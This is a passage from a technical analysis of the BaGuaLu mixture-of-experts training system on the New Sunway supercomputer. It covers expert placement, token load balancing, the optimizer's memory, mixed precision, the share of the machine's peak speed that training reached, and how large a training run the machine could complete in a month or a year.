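The reason is the amount of data. In the team's estimate, the all-reduce moves 16 times as much as the all-to-all. If we count the all-to-all as 1 unit of data and the bandwidth inside a supernode as 1, the time for each pattern is its data divided by the bandwidth of the links it uses:

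| Placement | All-reduce | All-to-all | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce inside, all-to-all across (MoDa) | 16 ÷ 1 = 16 | 1 ÷ (3/16) ≈ 5.3 | about 21 |
| All-to-all inside, all-reduce across | 16 ÷ (3/16) ≈ 85.3 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | about 86 |

Sending the all-to-all over the slow links makes it more than five times slower but adds only about 4 units, while sending the all-reduce over them would add 69. In this simple model, the operation that moves more data should always stay inside the supernode, and the exact bandwidth ratio affects only how much the choice matters.

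A factor of 16 is plausible for experts as big as BaGuaLu's. The gradients of a 604-million-parameter expert take up 1.2 GB at FP16, and with a common all-reduce method, each node sends about twice that. A token is 4,096 numbers, or 8 KB at FP16, and it crosses the network four times per layer. If each node processes about 4,600 tokens between updates, the all-reduce moves 16 times as much data as the all-to-all. They would move equal amounts at about 74,000 tokens per node.

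When the team ran both placements, MoDa reached 386 petaFLOP/s, 64 per cent more than the alternative's 235. The gain is much smaller than the fourfold difference in the table because nodes also spend time on arithmetic. If nodes never compute and communicate at the same time, the two measurements imply that everything other than this traffic takes about 80 of the table's units. The traffic would then take up about a fifth of each step with MoDa and just over half without it.

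Yuan and colleagues reached the same conclusion on Frontier, a very different machine, where data moves at up to 200 GB/s between GPUs in the same node but only 25 GB/s between nodes. They consider a model with eight experts running on eight nodes of eight GPUs each. One option is to put all eight experts in every node, so that tokens stay within a node but gradients have to travel between nodes. The other is to give each node eight copies of a single expert, which keeps gradients within the node but sends tokens between nodes. They argue that the first may be better for small models and the second for large ones, since gradient traffic grows with the number of parameters.

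The formula may be less accurate on other machines because it counts only bandwidth, and large all-to-alls can also suffer from congestion. On Frontier, Yuan and colleagues found that all-to-alls took much longer beyond 256 GPUs, the size of one rack, with latencies more than ten times higher than average. They suspected that other users' jobs were competing for the links between racks, so they limited each group of GPUs that exchange tokens to 256. BaGuaLu used nearly the whole New Sunway, so few other jobs would have competed with it.

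The result of the formula also depends on how many experts each token is sent to. BaGuaLu sends each token to one expert, while DeepSeek-V3 sends it to eight. With everything else unchanged, using eight experts would multiply the all-to-all traffic by eight and raise the totals in the table to about 59 and 93. MoDa's advantage would shrink from a factor of 4 to 1.6. For the 174-trillion-parameter model there is hardly any choice, because each expert exists only once and tokens have to cross the whole machine to reach it.

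The 2022 paper is inconsistent about the placement, as its passage on checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) describes the opposite arrangement. This is probably a mistake or left over from an earlier design, since the formula and the measured speeds both favour keeping the all-reduce inside.

### Giving every expert the same number of tokens

Even when the experts are well placed, a layer runs slowly if many processors have to wait for one overloaded expert, and with so many experts, one is almost always overloaded. Suppose a layer has 96,000 experts that receive 100 tokens each on average. A router that chose at random would still send about 145 to the busiest expert, so the layer would take 45 per cent longer than if the tokens were spread evenly. Real routers favour some experts over others, which makes the imbalance worse.

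BaGuaLu's remedy, called SWIPE, takes the tokens that overflow from popular experts and reassigns them, so that every expert receives an equal number. Take four workers with one expert each, and 16 tokens to process:

| Expert | Tokens the router chose to send | Tokens after SWIPE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 4 |

Without SWIPE, the layer takes as long as expert A needs for eight tokens, and the worker with expert D is idle for most of that time. SWIPE moves one of A's extra tokens to C and three to D, so the layer finishes in half the time. But four of the 16 tokens then go through an expert that the router did not choose.

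The usual alternative at the time was to give each expert a fixed capacity. Yuan and colleagues explain that the program then drops tokens that exceed the capacity and fills unused places with zeros. In the example, a capacity 25 per cent above the average is five tokens. Expert A would drop three of its eight tokens, and the program would send and process seven rows of zeros for the other experts. SWIPE drops no tokens and needs no padding, so it is faster.

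The effect of reassigning tokens on the model's quality is harder to judge. A reassigned token goes to an expert that has mostly learned from other kinds of token, so the result is likely to be less useful. The token's gradient also adjusts that expert to fit material it would not otherwise receive, which may make it less specialised. A token's path also depends on which other tokens are in the batch. Someone using the finished model one question at a time would probably want each token to go to the experts the router selects, and the model would then be running under different conditions from those it was trained in.

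BaGuaLu's loss curve is too short to show whether sending tokens to the wrong experts harms the model. In the first 500 steps, the experts have had little time to become different from one another, so a misrouted token should do little damage. Any harm would show up much later. Dropping tokens may well be worse than misrouting them. Yuan and colleagues found that X-MoE had a slightly lower loss than DeepSpeed-MoE, which drops more tokens, and they thought the extra tokens X-MoE kept might be the reason.

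Engineers have since found ways to balance the load with less interference. They either add a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss or shift the router's scores away from experts that have recently been busy. Zhai and colleagues report that these methods have largely removed the constant imbalance of early systems. In the runs they measured, the imbalance stayed below 1.2 times in 97.1 per cent of training steps, with occasional spikes of up to 2.6 times. They argue that such methods cannot prevent the spikes because they adjust for past loads without information about the next batch. SWIPE avoids this problem by acting on the current batch. BaGuaLu-2 leaves the tokens where the router sent them and frees memory whenever a spike occurs.

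Another approach is to copy the busy experts. In *TopoEP*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and on code, and found that the busiest expert in a layer received about seven times the average load. Training data is usually more varied, which evens out demand. Their system temporarily copies popular experts to other GPUs and splits the tokens between the copies, so every token still goes to the expert the router chose. Training became 6.2 to 11.4 per cent faster on 32 GPUs. They warn that changing the routing, for example by dropping tokens, can affect the model's quality.

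BaGuaLu's experts were too large to copy between processors efficiently. Each takes up 1.2 GB at 16 bits, about 128 times as much as the 9 MiB of an expert in the Qwen3 model. Sending a copy of one over the network would transfer as much data as sending 147,000 tokens. Moving the tokens was therefore the only way to keep network traffic low, regardless of the effect on the model.

### Sharing out the optimizer's memory

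Copies of experts also take up memory, most of it for the optimizer. Of the usual 16 bytes per parameter, 12 hold the master copy and the two running averages, which the program uses only once per step, when it updates the parameters.

A node in the 14.5-trillion-parameter run would hold ten experts, one per layer, with about 6 billion parameters in total. At 16 bytes per parameter, the experts alone would need 96.6 GB, which is more than the node's memory. If there are 40 copies of every expert, the machine also stores the same optimizer data 40 times.

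ParO, the team's partitioned optimizer, splits the optimizer data among the copies. With 40 copies, each node keeps the master values and running averages for one fortieth of the parameters. After the gradients are added up, the node updates its fortieth and sends the new values to the other 39 nodes. This cuts the optimizer data on each node from 12 bytes per parameter to 0.3, and the total for the ten experts from 96.6 GB to about 26 GB. ZeRO, which many GPU training programs use, works on the same principle.

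ParO need not add any network traffic. A common way to do an all-reduce has two halves. In the first, each node collects the complete sum for one part of the gradients, and in the second, the nodes share these sums with one another. ParO can update the parameters between the halves, then share the new parameters instead of the gradients.

It also saves time, because an update involves very little arithmetic and a lot of memory traffic. For each parameter, a typical optimizer reads 14 bytes and writes 14. At 240 GB/s, updating 6 billion parameters takes about 0.7 seconds, while updating one fortieth of them takes less than 0.02 seconds.

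The 174-trillion-parameter model cannot use ParO for its experts. Each of the 96,000 experts in a layer exists on only one node, so there are no other copies to share the work, and each node has to keep all the optimizer data for its own experts. The model still fits because it has only three layers. Its experts need 29 GB per node, about as much as the ten-layer model's experts need with ParO. Every node still has a copy of the attention blocks, but their optimizer data takes up only 2.4 GB, so dividing it would save little.

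Optimizer data also makes up most of a checkpoint. To restart properly after a crash, a program needs the master copy and both running averages, which take up 12 bytes per parameter. That is 174 terabytes for the 14.5-trillion-parameter model and 2.1 petabytes for the largest. At an illustrative speed of one terabyte per second, saving them would take about 3 minutes and 35 minutes, respectively. When all the copies of an expert are in one supernode, every supernode holds a different part of the model, so all of them must take part in saving it. The paper's checkpoint passage describes the opposite arrangement, in which a small part of the machine could save a complete model by itself.

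Loading the training data is a much smaller job, at least for text. At two bytes each, the 17.5 billion tokens take up 35 GB, which would fit in a single node's memory. Split equally among 96,000 nodes, that is under 400 KB per node. The images need more space. The main risk is that tens of thousands of processes open the same files at once and overwhelm the storage system, so programs on machines of this size usually split the data beforehand or have a few nodes read it for the rest.

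### A different precision for each layer

FP16 arithmetic is about four times as fast as FP32 on the SW26010-Pro, so the team had good reason to use it as much as possible. Neither of the two standard methods for mixed-precision training in Nvidia's Apex library worked well on the New Sunway, though most researchers using GPUs could turn one on with a line of code.

The milder recipe keeps the model in FP32 and converts numbers to FP16 just before an operation that can safely use it, such as a matrix multiplication. Operations that are sensitive to rounding, such as the exponentials in the attention block, stay in FP32. This is safe, but the program constantly converts numbers back and forth. Each conversion does no useful arithmetic but moves six bytes through main memory, four for the FP32 number and two for the FP16 one. In that time the chip could have done over 1,000 FLOP at FP16. A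 GPU has much faster memory, so the conversions slow it down less. On the New Sunway, the milder recipe was only 41.5 per cent faster than plain FP32.

The more aggressive recipe stores nearly the whole model in FP16 and keeps a master copy in FP32 for the updates. It needs few conversions, but the team ran into overflow, where a result exceeds 65,504, the largest FP16 number. Even modest values can cause this. Normalisation layers square their inputs, and 256 squared is already too large, as is the exponential of 12. Long sums can overflow too. Each output of an expert's second matrix adds up 73,728 products, so if a program keeps the running total in FP16, an average product of 0.9 is enough. A single infinite value produced by overflow can spread through the rest of the calculation and ruin the step.

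BaGuaLu chooses the precision layer by layer. Layers that do large matrix multiplications and tolerate rounding run entirely in FP16, and layers that risk overflow stay in FP32. The program converts numbers only between FP16 and FP32 layers, rather than around individual operations. This made training 92 per cent faster than FP32, and about 36 per cent faster than the milder mixed-precision method.

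The 92 per cent gain is still well short of a factor of four. If the FP16 layers did run four times as fast, they accounted for about 64 per cent of the original running time. The rest went on work that FP16 sped up less, such as communication, memory traffic and the layers left in FP32. The estimate is rough, because 16-bit numbers also halve some of the memory and network traffic.

The recipe requires somebody to decide which layers are safe. A layer that behaves well in a test as short as 500 steps can overflow later, when the parameters have grown. BF16, with its wider range, would remove most of this risk, and Zhai and colleagues quote BF16 speeds for the GPUs they used in BaGuaLu-2.

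### Sixty thousand lines of operators

None of these methods could run on unmodified standard AI software. On an Nvidia GPU, programs such as PyTorch do nearly all their arithmetic with libraries that Nvidia's engineers have tuned over many years. The BaGuaLu team had to write its own operators, the routines that carry out matrix multiplication, normalisation and the other basic steps of a model. These took more than 60,000 lines of hand-tuned C and C++.

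Code of this kind is slow to write. The code for each operator has to split the data into pieces that fit in 256 KB of local memory, assign cores to fetch them, pass them along the rows, and start loading the next piece before the cores finish the current one. Each operator needs a forward and a backward version, and many need both in FP16 and FP32. The conference listing for the paper names 25 authors, so the library averages about 2,400 lines per author, not counting the code for MoDa, SWIPE and ParO.

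Other machines without Nvidia chips have a milder form of the same problem. On Frontier, Yuan and colleagues found that two leading mixture-of-experts programs ran at less than 10 per cent of the AMD GPUs' peak speed, partly because their developers had written the key routines for Nvidia hardware. Yuan's team partly solved this by using Triton, a language that can generate code for GPUs from different makers.

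On the New Sunway, changing a model's design can require another round of manual work, as Guo and colleagues found when they had to replace GeLU.

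## How much of the machine's speed reached the training?

At its fastest, BaGuaLu used about 22 per cent of the New Sunway's peak FP16 speed. The 96,000 processors have a combined peak of 5.31 exaFLOP/s at that precision, and training the 1.93-trillion-parameter model sustained 1.18 exaFLOP/s. Training the 174-trillion-parameter model used only about 4 per cent of the peak. Engineers call this share utilisation, which is the sustained speed divided by the peak speed at the same precision.

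The BaGuaLu team reported speeds for each of its three models in mixed precision and entirely in FP32. The combined peak in FP32 is about 1.35 exaFLOP/s.

| Model | Mixed precision, petaFLOP/s | Share of FP16 peak | FP32, petaFLOP/s | Share of FP32 peak | Speed-up from mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion | 1,180 | 22% | 647 | 48% | 1.82 |
| 14.5 trillion | 1,002 | 19% | 525 | 39% | 1.91 |
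| 174 trillion | 230 | 4% | 198 | 15% | 1.16 |

The FP32 runs were slower but reached higher percentages of peak, because they are measured against a much lower peak. These percentages are uncertain because the chip's FP32 peak is uncertain, and using the higher of the two values in *New Sunway* would halve them.

### Where the rest of the time went

On a single large matrix multiplication, the basic operation in training, the compute cores reached 85.8 per cent of the FP16 peak, or about 47 teraFLOP/s per processor. But each processor averaged 12.3 teraFLOP/s while training the 1.93-trillion-parameter model. If all of the model's arithmetic ran as fast as the isolated multiplication, it would take 26 per cent of each step. The other 74 per cent would go to exchanging tokens and gradients, converting numbers between formats, updating the parameters and running the layers that had to stay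 in FP32.

The speed-up from mixed precision gives a second estimate. The chip is 3.94 times as fast at FP16 as at FP32, yet training became only 1.82 times faster. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, connects the two numbers. If a fraction p of the running time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

With s = 3.94 and an overall speed-up of 1.82, p is about 0.6, so only about 60 per cent of the FP32 running time benefited. If a step took 100 seconds in FP32, mixed precision would cut 60 of those seconds to about 15 and leave the other 40 unchanged, for a total of 55. The fast arithmetic would then fill about 28 per cent of the step, close to the 26 per cent from the first estimate.

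Even infinitely fast FP16 arithmetic would have made training only about 2.5 times faster than in FP32. To use much more of the machine's speed, the team would have had to shorten the 40 seconds spent on work other than arithmetic.

The two estimates agree less well for the 14.5-trillion-parameter model. The fast arithmetic takes up 22 per cent of a mixed-precision step by the first method and 31 per cent by the second. They probably differ because the formula counts the savings in network traffic as faster arithmetic.

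Guo and colleagues ran into the same limit on the same chip when they used neural networks to speed up their flame simulation. In FP32, the networks at first reached only 22.8 per cent of peak, which they attributed to small matrices and the slow GeLU function. Switching to FP16 made the matrix layers four times as fast but cut the networks' total running time by only 29 per cent. By Amdahl's law, the matrix layers had taken about 38 per cent of the running time before the switch.

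The matrices in the experts of BaGuaLu's largest model measure 4,096 by 73,728, much larger than the largest in the flame networks, which is 2,048 by 4,096. Wide experts suit this machine because each token crosses its network as 4,096 numbers regardless of the expert's width, so a wider expert does more arithmetic for the same traffic. A current-style model with many small experts would probably reach a lower utilisation with the same software.

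### Why was the largest model so slow?

For the 174-trillion-parameter model, Amdahl's law implies that only 19 per cent of the FP32 running time went on work that faster arithmetic could shorten.

A likely cause of this is the number of nodes that have to exchange tokens. A node would exchange them with about 2,400 others in the 14.5-trillion-parameter model, but with up to 95,999 in the largest. It has no more tokens to send in the larger model, so it sends many tiny messages, each with a fixed overhead. The size of the matrices cannot explain the problem, since the largest model's experts are very wide.

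These delays add up. If, for illustration, sending a message took two microseconds regardless of its size, one exchange with 96,000 nodes would take 0.19 seconds. Each training step has four exchanges per layer, so a three-layer model would spend 2.3 seconds per step on this delay alone. With 2,400 nodes and ten layers, the total would be 0.19 seconds. A program can reduce this time by bundling messages going to the same supernode.

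The optimizer also takes longer because ParO cannot divide the work on the experts. Each node needs over 0.2 seconds to update its roughly 2 billion parameters at the memory speeds the team measured. Larger batches would spread both delays over more useful arithmetic, but they also need more memory for intermediate results.

### Does a larger run waste more of the machine?

Engineers test how well a program scales in two ways. In a strong-scaling test, they add nodes but keep the total work the same, so a perfect program on 16 times as many nodes would finish 16 times sooner. In a weak-scaling test, the work grows with the number of nodes, so a perfect program would do 16 times as much in the same time. BaGuaLu became 12.5 times faster in the weak-scaling test and 11.3 times faster in the strong-scaling test, or 78 and 71 per cent of the ideal. Strong scaling is usually harder because each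 node has less arithmetic to do, while much of the overhead stays the same.

In the weak-scaling test, BaGuaLu lost about 6 per cent of its efficiency with each of the four doublings that make up a 16-fold increase. If the same loss applied to the 1.93-trillion-parameter model, its utilisation would have been about 28 per cent on a sixteenth of the nodes, compared with 22 per cent on all of them. Most of the waste was therefore already present in smaller runs, and splitting the machine among several smaller models would have recovered only a little of the lost speed.

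Aurora scaled better in a comparable test. Vooturi and colleagues kept about 90 per cent efficiency with their 220-billion-parameter model as they went from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles, a loss of about 2 per cent per doubling. However, their largest run used only about a tenth of Aurora's tiles, whereas BaGuaLu used nearly all of the New Sunway, and networks often cause more trouble as a job approaches the size of the whole machine.

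Physicists have run neural networks on even more of the New Sunway. *2^1296 Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations that used up to 40 million cores to find the lowest-energy states of grids of interacting quantum particles. The network calculates the weight of each arrangement of particles in the quantum state, and training adjusts the network to minimise the energy. The simulations reached 94 per cent efficiency in weak scaling and 72 per cent in strong scaling.

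This is good evidence that nearly the whole machine can work together on one neural-network program. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the network has only 421,953 parameters. They take up 3.4 MB at 64 bits each, so every process can hold a complete copy and test its own arrangements with little need to communicate. On the largest grid, the program does roughly 5,000 forward passes for every backward pass, and forward passes take over 95 per cent of the running time. At the end of each step, the processes combine their results into one large matrix and use it to update the parameters. The program has no experts on other nodes and uses no 16-bit arithmetic.

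The physicists also measured running times rather than FLOP/s, so their scaling results do not show how much of the machine's peak speed they reached. A program can scale almost perfectly while using very little of each processor's capacity. Liang and colleagues note that the small networks used in physics tend to use hardware inefficiently.

### What did the team count?

The BaGuaLu team measured its speeds with hardware counters, which are circuits in a processor that count the floating-point operations it carries out. This method is standard in supercomputing and works for any program, but the count includes every operation, whether or not it helps to train the model.

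To save memory, many training programs discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. This raises the arithmetic from 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token without teaching the model anything more. If BaGuaLu did this for the whole model, only about 17 percentage points of its 22 per cent were useful work. Counters also include the optimizer's arithmetic and any operations on zeros used as padding. In the 174-trillion-parameter model, the simplest kind of router would account for more than a third of the arithmetic per token.

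AI developers usually prefer a stricter measure, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). They work out how many FLOP the model needs for each token, multiply by the number of tokens processed per second, and divide by the machine's peak speed. Repeated calculations lower the result because they take time without adding to the FLOP count.

Zhai and colleagues trained a 423-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs with two settings for saving memory. MFU averaged 30.0 per cent in normal steps when the program repeated only selected calculations, but 24.6 per cent when it repeated the forward pass of every layer. The second setting does about a third more arithmetic than the model needs. Hardware counters would therefore have shown about 33 per cent for it, and someone looking only at the counters could easily pick the slower setting.

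Their full-scale run used 12,288 GPUs with a BF16 peak of 480 teraFLOP/s each. The combined peak was 5.9 exaFLOP/s, only 11 per cent more than that of BaGuaLu's 96,000 processors. The run sustained 2.01 exaFLOP/s, at an MFU of 35 per cent. That is 1.7 times the speed of the 1.93-trillion-parameter model on the New Sunway and twice that of the 14.5-trillion-parameter model, even though the method used for the Sunway figures tends to give higher results. The newer model also had smaller experts, which should have made high utilisation harder to reach.

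Still, 22 per cent is not unusually low for a large scientific machine. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model that predicts the forces between atoms. The training reached 1.2 exaFLOP/s on one exascale supercomputer and 1.0 on another, or 24 and 35.5 per cent of their FP32 peaks. BaGuaLu's best FP32 result was 48 per cent, or 24 per cent if the higher figure for the chip's peak is correct.

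Guo and colleagues counted only the useful operations in their neural networks and equation solvers, which they say is fewer than the machine performed. Their figure of 32.3 per cent of peak at FP32 is therefore probably an underestimate, and it is not directly comparable with BaGuaLu's figures.

Converting BaGuaLu's figures to MFU requires the number of tokens in a batch and the time per step. The team published neither, so outsiders cannot tell whether the useful speed was close to 1.18 exaFLOP/s or well below it. At 6 FLOP per active parameter, the 1.93-trillion-parameter model needs about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so 1.18 exaFLOP/s corresponds to at most 35 million tokens per second. If, hypothetically, each batch had contained 200 million tokens and each step had taken eight seconds, the model would have processed 25 million tokens per second, which is 0.84 exaFLOP/s of useful work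 and an MFU of 16 per cent.

The published figures are plausible, though. The two estimates of the share of time spent on fast arithmetic agree fairly well for the smallest model, and for the largest they are 5.0 and 5.5 per cent. This agreement suggests the speeds are consistent with one another, but it cannot show how much of the arithmetic was useful.

### Why did a benchmark run four times faster?

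In 2023, Lin, Yuan and colleagues reported that the New Sunway had reached over 5 exaFLOP/s on the HPL-MxP benchmark. That is more than 85 per cent of the machine's FP16 peak and over four times BaGuaLu's best speed, using only about 7 per cent more processors. The benchmark does not measure how fast the machine can train AI models, although it used to be called HPL-AI.

HPL-MxP solves a system of linear equations, as Linpack does, and doesn't train a model. The program first splits the matrix into two triangular ones. This step accounts for nearly all of the work, and the program does most of it in low precision. It then corrects the answer with more precise arithmetic. According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2023), the result is as accurate as that of an ordinary 64-bit calculation. The score is the number of FLOP that the ordinary method would need, about (2/3)n³ for n equations, divided by the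 running time.

The benchmark suits a machine with slow memory extremely well because it does so much arithmetic for each number it stores. Solving a system of 20 million equations takes about 13 million FLOP for every number in the matrix. A training step takes 6 FLOP per expert parameter for each token the expert receives, or 60,000 FLOP per parameter if it receives 10,000 tokens. In that case, the benchmark does over 200 times as much arithmetic per stored number as the training step.

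The benchmark also demands less of the network than training does. The nodes mostly pass blocks of the matrix along the rows and columns of a grid, and they can send the next block while they work on the current one. They do not need to send tokens to experts all over the machine or run an optimizer after every batch. The benchmark's utilisation is about the same as the 85.8 per cent that the BaGuaLu team measured for a single matrix multiplication, so communication must have added very little time.

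Frontier has a similar gap between its benchmark score and its training speed. TOP500 lists it at 9.95 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP, but the two leading mixture-of-experts programs that Yuan and colleagues tested there stayed below 10 per cent of peak. An HPL-MxP score is good evidence that a machine's processors and network work properly at full scale, but it is several times too high as an estimate of training speed.

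### Has better software closed the gap?

Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and their partners have continued to improve AI software for the SW26010-Pro. Their work has made training considerably faster, though it is probably still slower than on well-tuned GPU clusters.

*SWattention* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the attention layers. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head (one of several units that compare the tokens in parallel) produces a table of 67 million scores, which takes up 134 MB at 16 bits per score. The local memory of a whole core group holds only 16 MB, so a simple program has to write the table to main memory and read it back several times. *SWattention* adapts FlashAttention, a GPU method that calculates the table in blocks small enough for local memory, without ever storing the whole table. *SWattention* also fetches the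 next block while the cores work on the current one.

Attention became about 2.0 times faster in FP32 and 2.5 times faster in mixed precision. The program could handle texts of up to 16,000 tokens without running out of memory. Whole models trained up to 1.26 times faster. If the 2.5-fold and 1.26-fold gains come from the same test, Amdahl's law implies that attention originally took about a third of the running time.

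A second project dealt with the chip's awkward number of core groups, six. Matrix dimensions in AI models are usually divisible by high powers of two but often not by six. If a program cuts a multiplication into 16 equal tiles, six core groups need three rounds to finish them, and two groups are idle in the last round. The core groups are busy for 16 of 18 slots, or 89 per cent. Cutting the work into 64 tiles raises this to 97 per cent, but smaller tiles reuse data less well and need more coordination.

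*SwFormer* (Wu, Zhu and Chen, 2025) speeds up training for programs that treat all six core groups as one processor, as BaGuaLu does. Most earlier work had tuned operators for a single core group. Before training begins, SwFormer tests different ways of cutting each operation into tiles and keeps the fastest. It trained GPT-3-style models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters up to 1.27 times faster than earlier Sunway libraries, including *SWattention*. It also reorders tiles from different operations so that the core groups spend less time idle, for a further speed-up of up to 1.32 times on similar models.

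If both maximum gains applied to the same model, the combined speed-up would be about 1.68 times. But these gains are relative to older Sunway software, so they do not measure what share of the chip's peak speed the new software reaches. BaGuaLu's hand-tuned operators may also have been better or worse than the libraries in the comparison.

If network traffic takes up a fifth of a BaGuaLu step, as the team's tests of MoDa suggest, and the new software makes everything else 1.68 times faster, the whole step would be about 1.5 times faster. As a rough upper estimate, that would raise utilisation from 22 to about 33 per cent, or roughly 1.7 exaFLOP/s. Nobody has reported training a language model at that speed on the New Sunway. Reaching it would require both maximum gains to carry over from dense models of up to 13 billion parameters to a mixture of experts on 96,000 processors.

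## How large a training run could the machine complete in a month or a year?

At a sustained 1 exaFLOP/s, the New Sunway would complete about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training in 30 days and 3.2 × 10^25 in a year. A month is slightly too short for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and eight months would be enough for one the size of the original GPT-4's. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing, would take about 16 years on this machine.

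One exaFLOP/s is a round figure, a little below BaGuaLu's best measured speed of 1.18. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the machine would do

10^18 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP per day

At that rate it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 116 days and 10^26 in about 3.2 years.

### Two worked examples

Take a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size of Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022. By the 6-FLOP rule it needs

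6 × 70 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^12 ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The New Sunway would finish in about 7 days. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the same rule gives

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 38 days' work.

The seven-day figure is the less realistic of the two, because the model is too small for the machine. With four million tokens per batch, the run has 350,000 steps, and each must finish in 1.7 seconds. If the program split the model among 32 nodes, the machine would hold 3,000 copies, and each copy would get about 1,300 tokens per step. Every node would also have to send nearly 9 GB within those 1.7 seconds to add up the gradients. Larger batches would help, but beyond a certain size each extra token in a batch improves the model less. Training four such models at once, each on a quarter of the machine, would probably be better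 and would take 27 days.

The larger run is easier to divide among the machine's processors. At 60 million tokens per batch, each step could take 13 seconds. But BaGuaLu reached its best speeds with one very wide expert per token, while DeepSeek-V3 sends every token to eight small experts. If that difference halved the speed, training would take 76 days.

### How many H100s is that?

Most people in the field measure computing power in Nvidia H100 GPUs. An H100 peaks at 1,979 teraFLOP/s at FP8, an 8-bit format, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and at half that at 16 bits. At 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation, which is good but not exceptional, it sustains about 0.4 petaFLOP/s. The New Sunway therefore trains as fast as about 2,500 H100s at 1 exaFLOP/s, or nearly 3,000 at BaGuaLu's best speed, with each H100 doing the work of about 32 Sunway processors.

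DeepSeek trained V3 in about 54 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The cluster, which fits in one ordinary data hall, averaged 0.7 exaFLOP/s, or 0.34 petaFLOP/s per GPU. At that rate, reaching 1 exaFLOP/s would take about 2,900 GPUs instead of 2,500. The same training run might take 96,000 Sunway processors a little over a month.

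Epoch AI also measures data centres in H100 equivalents, but it compares theoretical peak 8-bit speeds and ignores utilisation. If the SW26010-Pro is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, BaGuaLu's 96,000 processors equal about 2,700 H100s by its method. The two methods happen to agree closely, so it is reasonable to compare the New Sunway with Epoch's figures for other sites.

### Better software, half the machine, and a less perfect year

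The table shows how the compute budget changes with speed. The first row assumes half the machine is used, as in BaGuaLu's 500-step run. The last row assumes that all the later improvements in Sunway software carry over to a full-scale run, which nobody has shown.

| Case | Sustained exaFLOP/s | FLOP in 30 days | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the machine | 0.6 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 193 days |
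| Round figure | 1.0 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 116 days |
| BaGuaLu's best speed | 1.18 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 98 days |
| Best case for later software | 1.7 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 68 days |

BaGuaLu also left some of the machine unused. Using all of the roughly 107,000 nodes that *New Sunway* lists would raise the figures in the last three rows by about 12 per cent. In every case, a year's training comes to between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

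These figures all assume that every operation the hardware counters recorded was useful. If a quarter of those operations were repeated forward calculations, BaGuaLu's best useful speed would fall to about 0.9 exaFLOP/s, and half the machine would complete only 1.4 × 10^25 useful FLOP in a year.

They also assume that nothing breaks. There are no published failure rates to work from here, but an example gives a sense of the problem. Suppose each node fails once in ten years on average. Among 96,000 nodes, one would then fail every 55 minutes, and a program that cannot continue without it has to restart from its last checkpoint. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a checkpoint takes up about 8 terabytes, or 8 seconds of writing at one terabyte per second. A standard formula puts the best interval between checkpoints at

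√(2 × time to save × time between failures) = √(2 × 8 × 3,285) ≈ 229 seconds

Saving every four minutes would use up about 7 per cent of the machine's time, counting the saves and the work lost in each failure. If each restart took five minutes, restarts would take another 9 per cent, and the 38-day run would last about 45 days. Slower storage or less reliable nodes could make these losses much larger. Spare nodes that can take over quickly would reduce them.

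The last assumption is that the training run has the machine to itself. The New Sunway exists mainly for scientific simulation, and a year-long run would shut out every other user as well as the developers' own experiments. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* points out, but developers also need computing power to test designs, settings and data. A team that could use the New Sunway for half the year, and spent half of that time on experiments, would have about 8 × 10^24 FLOP left for its final model.

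A developer could in principle reach 10^26 by training for 3.2 years, but it would probably be a mistake, because training methods improve in the meantime. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year. A developer who waited 14 months, then trained for 11 with the newer methods, would match the result of the 3.2-year run more than a year sooner. Under that assumption, no run should last longer than about 11 months, however large the model. If methods improved more slowly, longer runs would make sense. Epoch AI has modelled the longest sensible training run in more detail, using trends in algorithms, hardware and budgets.

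### The runs and data centres of 2026

When papers about the New Sunway first appeared in 2021, its computing power was impressive even by AI companies' standards. Training GPT-3, then about a year old, had used around 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take three and a half days at 1 exaFLOP/s. The machine has stayed about the same size since, while training compute for the largest language models has grown roughly fivefold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Five years of growth at that rate multiplies compute by about 3,000.

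| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Time at 1 exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 3.5 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 38 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 16 years |
| Largest models of 2026, one forum estimate | 1.3 × 10^27 | 41 years |

The first two rows of the table are more reliable than the others because the developers published both the model's size and the number of tokens. The GPT-4 and Grok 4 figures are Epoch's estimates. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is the source of the last figure and suggests that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are in this range. Neither company has confirmed this. The figure is not surprising, though, because it is only 2.6 times Grok 4's, and the trend would predict a fivefold rise that year. Even with the best-case software,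 the New Sunway would need 24 years for such a run.

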